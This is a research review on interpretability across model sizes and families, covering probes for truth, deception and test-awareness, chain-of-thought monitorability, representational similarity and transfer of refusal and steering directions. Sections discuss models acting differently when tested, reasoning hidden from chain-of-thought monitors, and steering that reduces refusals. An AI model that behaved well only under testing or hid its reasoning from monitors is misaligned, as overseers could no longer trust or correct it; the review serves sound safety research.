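*The Geometry of Truth* presents evidence from three sizes of Llama 2 that a truth direction appears in sufficiently large models. Ravfogel and colleagues show with a one-layer toy model that a truth direction can also appear in a small model when the data is simple enough. It is harder to say what it means if a truth probe becomes more accurate as models grow.

A probe for truth can be more accurate in a large model than in a small one just because the large model has learned more facts, even if both represent truth in the same way. A small model may have learned that Paris is in France but not that Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso, and it can't mark a statement as true if it hasn't learned whether it is. Suppose a probe is always right about facts the model has learned and otherwise guesses, with half of its guesses right. If the small model has learned 60% of the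 facts tested and the large one 90%, the probe will be 80% accurate in the small model and 95% accurate in the large one. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only statements that every model in the comparison answers correctly.

A linear probe has one parameter per dimension, so it fits its training labels more easily in a wider model. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on new statements, preferably about topics that were not in the training data.

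Deception is even harder to study across model sizes, because a model deceives only if it represents the truth and says something else on purpose. A small model that makes a false statement may be mistaken. If researchers instruct it to lie, a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception. If deception probes work better on larger models, the reason could therefore be that those models are more able to deceive, rather than that their representations are easier to read. A probe's failure on a 1-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about how well the method would work on a model that can plan a deception.

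### Awareness of being tested

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reported that this ability scales with model size according to a power law, which would let researchers forecast it in larger models.

Researchers used 203 pairs of prompts that contrast testing with deployment. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for the other to get a direction. They then tested how well this direction separated 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. They measured this separation by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other, where 0.5 is chance. For each model, they reported how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5,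 and this distance grew with model size.

The evidence for a law is thin:

- The paper refers to 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, which it excluded from the main analysis. It also gives no exponent for the power law.
- Gemma-3 is the only included family with more than two sizes, and its largest model, at 27 billion parameters, departs from the trend.
- Qwen did not show the expected rise. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded it because of these anomalous results and because other researchers had reported that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. The exclusion removed the main counterexample.
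- The distance from chance can't exceed 0.5, so no rising power law can continue indefinitely.

The score also treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7, so a direction that systematically labels tests as ordinary use would count as awareness. The score depends on the chat template too, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was substantially higher with the default template than with two alternatives.

Manek (2026) tested the law on 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, using a similar probe and the same 400 prompts. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, that layer's position (0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end), and how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

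| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
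| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

The scores rise and fall with size in Qwen and drop steadily in Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, sampling noise typically moves an AUROC by about 0.03, so Gemma 2's fall from 0.756 to 0.586 is far too large to be noise. The score for Gemma 2 27B may not be clearly above chance, because picking the best of 46 layers inflates it. These results are strong evidence against a universal power law, although Gemma 2 has only three sizes and Llama 3.2 only two.

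Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. Models given the first 60% of a question did not reproduce the rest, and every model predicted the questions less accurately than similar ones. Qwen's training data may still have included other writing about AI tests, but simple memorisation does not seem to justify leaving Qwen out.

The paper's main positive finding is that awareness moves from late layers in small models to early ones in large models. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. But there may be a simpler explanation for Qwen 2.5 14B. The model has 48 layers, so a position of 0.021 is the first layer by the paper's definition. Manek recorded activations before that layer's attention step, when each one is just the embedding of a single token and contains nothing about the rest of the prompt.

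Manek also calculated the direction from the activation at the answer letter, A or B. At the first layer, this direction can only reflect the difference between the two letters' embeddings. An AUROC of 0.754 would then mean that test prompts and ordinary prompts differ in wording or formatting that happens to fall differently along that direction, not that the model recognises a test. Chaudhary and colleagues found similarly early peaks, at layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B and layer 3 in Gemma-3 27B. Any future test of a size trend should compare the probe with a simple word-count classifier and use test and deployment prompts with matching vocabulary.

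Manek concludes that models generally represent more than they express, because the AUROC usually exceeds the accuracy of their answers. But AUROC and accuracy are on different scales. Gemma 2 2B's AUROC of 0.756 corresponds to an accuracy of about 69% at the best threshold, if the probe's scores are normally distributed. The model was right 77% of the time when asked, so it did better than its probe. Llama 3.2 1B, which had the highest AUROC, gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. The scoring searched for keywords such as "evaluation" and "deployment", so it could also misread an answer that mentioned both.

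### Reasoning that is not written down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of harmful plans. Monitoring works less well if a model can do the important reasoning without writing it down.

Larger models can probably do more steps of computation before they need to write anything down, because they tend to have more layers. When a transformer computes a token, information passes through each layer once, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the 70B version has 80. A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, then reading it back in at the first layer and continuing from there.

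OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the model produced by pretraining, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

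Perplexity usually falls when developers add parameters, but more data, better data or a better architecture can lower it too. A small recent model might therefore do more unwritten reasoning than a large older one. Hu and colleagues found a comparable pattern in models' representations, whose similarity to those of a strong model followed test scores more closely than parameter count.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The post adds that architecture can strengthen the effect, and cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Looped transformers pass information through the same layers more than once, which gives them more steps per token without adding parameters. Parameter count would therefore underestimate a looped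 model's capacity for unwritten reasoning.

The trend over time is clearer than the trend with size. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. Successive frontier models differ in data, architecture and training as well as size, so this doubling can't be attributed to size alone. The result is evidence about frontier models themselves, whereas all the probing results above come from open-weight models. But it measures what the models can do and doesn't show how they do it internally.

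Monitoring also fails if a model can control what its chain of thought reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models in two open-weight families were somewhat better at controlling their chains of thought when asked, though the gains shrank at larger sizes. Control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control, so the effect of post-training seems to depend on how developers do it.

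Developers may be able to avoid some of the loss of monitorability by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's performance while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computation for each answer.

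## Whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

Much reasoning about safety across models relies on the argument that two models with similar representations should behave similarly, because a model computes its behaviour from its representations. If this argument held, a developer who knew that one model stays honest under pressure could measure how similar a second model's representations are and skip some of its testing.

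Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because behaviour also depends on what the rest of the network does with the representations.

### Identical vectors, opposite answers

Suppose two models have each given a correct answer, and the user may object. Both models use the same two numbers to represent how well the facts support the answer and how strongly the user objects. Each model's output layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of keeping the answer.

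| | Output weights | Keeps the answer with no objection (1, 0) | Keeps the answer after a strong objection (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 and −1 | 95% | 88% |
| Model B | 1 and −3 | 73% | 12% |

The two models' vectors are identical, so CKA, RSA and every other similarity measure would give a perfect score. But when someone objects to an answer, model A usually keeps it and model B usually changes it. A test that includes no objections would miss most of this difference.

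Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA measures how far the best linear readouts of two models agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A CKA score therefore reflects the information someone could extract from the models' vectors, but behaviour depends on the information each model actually uses. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that RSA, CKA and Procrustes were never meant to show that two systems share a mechanism.

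Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that either a network's representations or its outputs can change while the other stays the same. They study a network with two layers of weights, which turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Changing W₂ alone changes the outputs but not the hidden vectors. Changing W₁ and adjusting W₂ to compensate changes the hidden vectors but not the outputs. They used this second kind of change to arrange a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, arranging the vectors for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted labels.

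Ordinary training doesn't produce elephants, and the same paper offers a possible reason. When the weights contain small random errors, the expected loss rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs. All solutions that minimise this sum have the same table of similarities between inputs, which the training data determines. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs guarantees a shared table. Networks that compute similar functions should therefore have similar representations only if something in training favours small, robust weights. Weight decay is one candidate, and Shi and colleagues found that it made simple networks agree more reliably.

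Even among these robust solutions, two networks can have the same table but compute different functions. The paper's formulas imply that a network trained to output the negative of every target would have the same table as one trained on the targets themselves.

Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar representations either. If two language models gave exactly the same probabilities for every token in every context, their final vectors would match up to an invertible linear map, under a mild condition. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that models with nearly the same probabilities can still have very different representations. For example, two models might both give "Paris" 99.9% and split the remaining 0.1% between "Lyon" and "London" in opposite proportions. Their predictions are almost the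 same by the usual measure, KL divergence, but their vectors may be arranged quite differently, because the arrangement also determines the probabilities of unlikely words. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well.

### Two models under pressure from a user

In Jeong's study of emotions, two models with similar representations behaved differently. The instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B arrange 21 emotions in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.81, close to the average for the families in the study. Jeong compared their behaviour in ten scenarios. In each, the model first answered a factual question correctly, then a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over five increasingly forceful turns. Qwen abandoned its correct answer in eight scenarios and Llama in two.

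Llama was also better than Qwen at following instructions about form, such as "Respond in exactly 3 sentences". Llama scored 0.85 out of 1 and Qwen scored 0.61, counting only the tasks that each model could do.

A gap of eight to two is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02 on an exact test), but ten scenarios are too few to establish its size. Qwen's true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and Llama's from about 3% to 56%.

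Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises downstream of the emotion representation. This may be right, but the experiment can't show where the difference arises. The emotion vectors come from short passages about other people's feelings, not from the arguments with the user. There is little reason to expect the relative positions of the "gloomy" and "proud" vectors to determine whether a model sticks to a fact when a user disputes it. The two models might represent an insistent user very differently, but Jeong did not compare those representations. Llama is also twice the size of Qwen, so it may have been more confident in the answers to begin with.

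The pair is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that models with similar representations in one domain will behave alike in another. It does not show whether similarity on the relevant inputs would predict behaviour. Jeong also points out that this is only one pair, and that the scenarios involve neutral facts rather than harmful requests.

### Similar representations of the same problems

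In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) avoid this mismatch by comparing representations on the problems the models had to solve. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their analysis covers the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which answered between 24.5% and 70.9% of the problems correctly.

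For each model, one paper found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA similarity between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that language models process a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer. This is plausible, since early layers have to process the same text, but the numbers need checking because the paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 in "deep" layers and does not explain how that fits with the 0.274.

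Perhaps more surprisingly, CKA was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Usama and Chang suggest that attention becomes more diffuse on hard problems, making the models' representations more alike.

Each group contains only about 200 problems, so at a width of 2,048 the chance score for CKA could be as high as 0.91. Without knowing the actual chance score, we can't interpret a difference of 0.07. In the same study, untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity may therefore have nothing to do with what the models learned, which would help explain why it doesn't predict their answers.

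Usama and Chang also ran a causal test. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. (They do not explain how they applied a probe to models of a different width.) They then removed the directions that the probes relied on and counted how many answers changed:

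- On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, or roughly one answer in total.
- On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% changed across eight models.

They conclude from this that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, a direction that predicts success may not encode the answer. It might represent how long or unfamiliar a problem is, and removing it could leave the answer unchanged even if the model relies heavily on other shared information. The test shows that one weakly shared signal has little effect on answers, but the paper makes the much broader claim that most of the similarity plays no part in producing them.

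### Large changes in behaviour with little change in geometry

Base and instruct versions of the same model provide a cleaner comparison. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, used such pairs in a study of social bias in 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families. (This is Hyejun Jeong, not the author of the emotion study.)

One set of questions asked things like which of two people had done something, without giving enough information to tell, and included "unknown" as an option. The instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B changed more than half of their base models' biased answers to "unknown". When another set of questions offered only two people to choose from, the stereotypes returned, especially in small models. GPT-4o mini, for example, often chose "unknown" when it could, but leaned towards women when it had to pick someone.

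Abstaining can make the remaining answers more biased. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B dropped more of its anti-stereotypical answers than its stereotypical ones. Its bias score on questions with enough information to answer rose from 18 to 31, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is fully stereotypical. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the same score fell from 31 to 5.

Despite these changes, the base and instruct versions had very similar representations. Across the five pairs in the paper's summary, CKA between matching layers averaged 0.94 to 0.99, with the largest differences in the late layers. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly taught the models to abstain and left their representations mostly unchanged.

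The behavioural half of this conclusion is well supported, but a CKA of 0.99 does not mean that nothing important changed. Suppose that a base model's activations vary along one main direction, and that tuning adds a new, unrelated direction for "I should abstain" with a tenth as much variance. CKA between the two versions would be:

1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

The new direction barely changes the similarity score, but later layers could give it enough weight to determine every answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken's feature for copyright refusals suggests that a single direction can have this much influence in a real model. A high similarity score can therefore miss a difference in the representations that determines behaviour, as well as a difference in how the model uses them.

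A base model and its tuned version can look almost the same on a similarity measure even when only one of them declines to give a biased answer. Hyejun Jeong and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts might get past the learned abstention and expose the underlying bias, but they did not test this.

### How strong the link is when researchers measure it

Unlike the studies above, the ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues measures how well similarity predicts behaviour across many pairs of models. It uses groups of classifiers that share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed. Similarity is measured at the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the classification layer, as *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains, so similarity should be most likely to predict behaviour there.

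The table gives the correlation between CKA and agreement in the models' answers. A positive number means that more similar pairs disagreed less often.

| Model | Is a film review positive? | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| ALBERT | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The correlation between similar representations and similar behaviour is moderate on film reviews for all three models, but on the harder language task it almost disappears for two of them. A developer could not tell in advance which case applies to a new task. These models also differ only by seed, so the correlations may not hold for models from different companies, which are less alike.

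Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested whether representational similarity predicts how well two models work together. They used 23 open-weight instruct models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 276 pairs including each model paired with itself. They measured similarity separately, by having the models read ordinary text and averaging CKA over all pairs of layers.

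In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave a second model its first letter and a one-word hint. Falcon3-10B chose "Moon" and gave the hint "Night", and GPT-OSS-20B wrongly guessed "Midnight". When GPT-OSS-20B played with another copy of itself, the second copy correctly guessed "mystery" from the hint "puzzle". The predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pairs of models than for the least similar.

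Two other games involved money. In one, both players could pay into a pot that grew by 30% and was then split equally. In the other, each player demanded part of a dollar, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than a dollar. An increase in CKA from 0 to 1 predicted totals about 35% higher in the pot game and 30% higher in the demand game. The effect was only 4.5% in a fourth game, where players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess and the best strategy is always to choose zero.

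Pairs of models with more similar representations produced less varied creative work. The two models in each pair brainstormed together, then each wrote its own story, biography, haiku or account of the benefits of a holiday. For haiku, an increase in CKA from 0 to 1 predicted about 3.4 fewer distinct responses out of ten. Quality did not change reliably with CKA.

Some models are simply better at these games than others, so the researchers used a regression that allows for this:

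outcome for models i and j = α + β · CKA(i, j) + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

Here uᵢ and vⱼ represent each model's general tendency, and β is the effect of similarity. The effect also remained after controlling for differences in general knowledge. After controlling for how far apart the players' choices were, it remained in both money games but not in the two-thirds game.

When Potter and colleagues also controlled for family, tokenizer, size difference and whether a model was playing itself, similarity remained the strongest of these predictors, but going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by only 0.06 standard deviations. The effect within a particular game may be larger, depending on whether they standardised outcomes separately for each game or across all games together. In either case, the 66% figure does not isolate the effect of similarity.

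Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted the outcomes best. Potter and colleagues suggest that shared associations between words may explain this, which fits the guessing game well. Wu and Khosla note that a high score on ordinary text can come from shared words as well as shared meaning. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether two models have similar goals or would cooperate in a plan their developers had forbidden.

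### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models by their behaviour. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

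Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where the regression predicts 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since two strong models would both choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

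Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

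Later work suggests that such overlap greatly reduces the value of asking several models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent models:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same question. This matters for any developer who uses one model to check another, because the checker may make the same mistake.

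A correlation between errors can also be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common. Two forecasters who always gave a probability of 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, for example with human forecasters.

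None of these studies of errors measured the models' representations. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations could explain the shared errors, and both kinds of similarity seem to increase with capability. But shared training data could cause both, and the pairs of models with the most similar representations need not be the pairs that share the most errors. Testing the explanation would require measuring representations and errors in the same pairs of models, with capability held fixed.

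### Which behaviours similarity predicts

Similarity between models' representations seems most useful for predicting behaviours that depend on how a model processes its input, such as guessing a partner's word from a hint. It may also help predict shared weaknesses, because attacks found on one model more often work on others that are internally similar. Jeong and colleagues list this transfer of attacks among the ways researchers gauge similarity between models.

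Similarity between two models' representations is a poor guide to behaviours that can change through a small shift in the activations or in how later layers use them. These include whether a model abstains from a biased answer and, on weaker evidence, whether it gives in to an insistent user. Many safeguards may be just as easy to change, since developers usually add them after pretraining has formed most of the model's representations. A developer could reasonably use a high similarity score to decide which weaknesses to look for in a second model, but would still have to test that model's safeguards directly.

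## Whether probes and steering vectors can be moved between models

Researchers test how similar two models' representations are by translating a probe or steering vector from one model's activation space into the other's and checking whether it still works. This is a more direct test than any similarity score.

### How researchers carry a direction across

Suppose the tool is a refusal direction: model A's average activation for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones. Adding it makes A refuse more often. Carrying it to model B takes five steps:

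1. Run both models on the same prompts and record one activation per prompt from each. Most studies use the last token.
2. Choose a layer in each model, often at the same relative depth.
3. Fit a map from A's activations X to B's activations Y. The usual method is ridge regression, which subtracts the averages and then finds the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖². The penalty λ keeps W small wherever the data contain little information. Some researchers use a rotation or a small neural network instead.
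4. Multiply the refusal direction by W and rescale the result to a standard length.
5. Add the carried direction to B's activations on new prompts. Compare its effect with that of a direction built in B itself, and with random directions of the same length.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, summarise the last step as a recovery score:

recovery = (result with carried tool − result with no tool) / (result with B's own tool − result with no tool)

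If B normally refuses 2% of harmless prompts, 92% with its own direction and 47% with the carried one, recovery is 50%.

For example, suppose A represents each prompt by two numbers, the first for formality and the second for harm. A formal, harmless prompt is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. A casual, harmful prompt is (0, 1) in A and (2, 0) in B. The linear map that fits both prompts is (a, b) → (2b, a). It predicts that a formal, harmful prompt, (1, 1) in A, will be (2, 1) in B, and running B on such a prompt tests the prediction. If the harmful requests in the sample also happened to be more formal, A's refusal direction might be (1, 2), which the map converts to (4, 1).

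How well steering transfers between models can depend on how their layers are matched. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compared several ways of transferring refusal steering from Llama 3.2 1B to other models. A method that learns which layers to combine worked well in two larger Llama models and much less well in two Qwen models. Matching layers by relative depth had almost no effect in three of these four models but was the best method in the fourth.

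### Three meanings of a shared direction

The claim that models share a refusal direction can mean three things:

- The same method, applied separately to each model, finds a refusal direction in all of them.
- A map between two models carries one model's direction close to the other's.
- The carried direction changes the second model's behaviour as that model's own direction does, and unrelated directions of the same length do not.

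Researchers often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. *HARC* (2026), for example, applied one method to five model families and found directions for harmfulness and refusal in each. At the end of the prompt, the two directions were clearly separate in Llama and Gemma but more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. These results support only the first claim, because the study did not move a direction from one model to another.

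A direction that separates two kinds of prompt may have no effect even on the model it came from. In the first test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harm direction reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's judgements. The harm direction reversed none when the researchers repeated the test with a random direction of the same length as a control.

Nor does a carried direction have to lie close to the target's own to have the right effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) carried emotion vectors between models that process both images and text. In the pairs involving Ministral-3, vectors derived from text had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target's own vectors, but they still steered the target towards the intended emotions. (These cosines are low but far above the 0.02 or so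 that is typical of random directions at a width of 4,096.)

### Transfer within a family

Transfer is easiest between models of different sizes from one family. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested three such pairs: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Stitching means running the first layers of one model, mapping the activations into the second model's activation space, and finishing the computation in the second model's last layers. If the combined model predicts text well, the second model can use the first one's representations.

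A Gemma hybrid that began in the 2B model and finished in the 9B model had a perplexity of about 27, worse than the 2B model alone (about 12) or the 9B model alone (about 11). The GPT-2 hybrid did about as well as the smaller GPT-2. Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids' performance as close to that of the original models, which is too favorable a description of the Gemma result.

The same maps can move a whole sparse autoencoder. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, Chen and colleagues map an activation down to the small model, compute its features there, and map the reconstruction back up. Since the maps are linear apart from a constant, they can combine all three steps in the weights of a new autoencoder. The new autoencoder works better than chance but much worse than one trained on the large model. One reason is that it can only detect features within a subspace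 that has no more dimensions than the small model's activations, which for Gemma means 2,304 of 3,584. It is more useful as a starting point for further training, and in the Pythia pair it reduced the computation needed to reach a given quality by 30–50%.

Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language also worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

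Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a linear map plus a constant relates the internal representations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted such a map between Gemma-2 2B and 9B on general text and chat data, then used it to move steering vectors between the two models. In both directions, a transferred vector that reduces refusals had about the same effect as one found directly in the target model. Transferred vectors and vectors found in the 9B model also shifted its answers to multiple-choice questions about its own tendencies in similar ways.

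This is good evidence for one closely related pair, although the refusal test used only 15 responses at each steering strength and mainly compared the transferred vector with the native vector, not a random one. The paper's formula also adds the map's constant to each transferred vector. The constant should cancel, because a steering vector is the difference between two average activations and the map adds the same constant to both. Chen and colleagues leave it out.

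Earlier results were less encouraging for linear maps. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, both for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, fitted it on the same data that defined the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. Nonlinearity has mattered little in later work. When Armstrong and colleagues replaced a linear map with a nonlinear one, the share of variance explained rose by only 0.05.

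### Transfer between families

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about transfer between families.

The negative result concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) studied this in four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, after inducing it in each. Syed measured misalignment by counting how many of 115 prompts drew unwanted code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced that count by 21 to 51, and subtracting random directions reduced it far less in three of the four models.

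Directions carried between families reduced unwanted code in six of the twelve ordered pairs, by 13 to 46 responses, but in all six a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that carried directions affect behaviour, but not misalignment specifically. This criticism may also apply to earlier work by Jiralerspong and Bricken, who used their crosscoder to carry a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen and found very similar effects in both. Syed points out that they did not test random directions.

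Syed's experiment is a weak test of whether the models share a misalignment direction. The intervention changed only the last layer's activation at the last prompt token, which can affect little beyond the first token of the response. Any change strong enough to stop a response from opening with code might therefore look like a success. The transferred vectors may also have been too long. In Llama, random vectors had a large effect when they were as long as the transferred ones, but almost none when they were as long as Llama's own misalignment vector.

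Armstrong and colleagues got the positive result by transferring three tools between 11 instruct models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. The first tool was a refusal direction, which they tested by making models refuse harmless requests. This test covered only 100 pairs because Mistral rarely refused anything and could not serve as a target. The second was a correctness direction, used to pick the right answer from several candidates on two sets of questions, ARC and TruthfulQA. The third was a probe for whether a film review is positive. The table gives average recovery for the first two tools and accuracy for the third, where the targets' own probes scored 89.5%.

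| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness (ARC) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Review probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like the tool's own but from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same questions, plus prompts from the tool's own datasets | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

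Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the failure that Syed found did not recur. Family and size hardly mattered once the map's data included prompts of the right kind. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise average recovery from 54% to 102%. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal direction recovered 101% of the effect in the 70B Llama, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

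### Why the map's training data matters so much

The two-dimensional example can explain most of the table. Suppose the researcher fits the map only on harmless prompts, so that A's second number is always 0. The data contain no information about where to map harm, so ridge regression maps it to zero. The fitted map is (a, b) → (0, a), which sends the refusal direction (1, 2) to (0, 1) instead of (4, 1). The resulting direction is 76° off and steers B towards formality.

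Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score c, the fraction of a direction's length that remains after the regression has shrunk the parts with too little data. In the example, only the 1 in (1, 2) remains, so c is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If a linear map really does connect the two models, they prove that the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the right one satisfies:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

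Here κ is at least 1 and depends on how unevenly the true map stretches different directions. For refusal, c was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the extra prompts. If κ were 1, the largest possible error would fall from about 28° to 6°. Refusal transfers with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those with c below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The score is useful because it requires no labels from B, but it doesn't show which source model to use. As a second check, the researchers replaced B's activations on ordinary prompts with ones mapped from A and measured how much B's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67% without any extra prompts.

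*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that maps fitted on factual questions failed on arithmetic, with an average R² of −3.83, where always predicting the average would score 0. The paper concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces. However, the later study found that a single map fitted on nine subjects did about as well on each subject as a map fitted to that subject alone. The earlier failure therefore came from applying a map outside its training data, not from separate subspaces.

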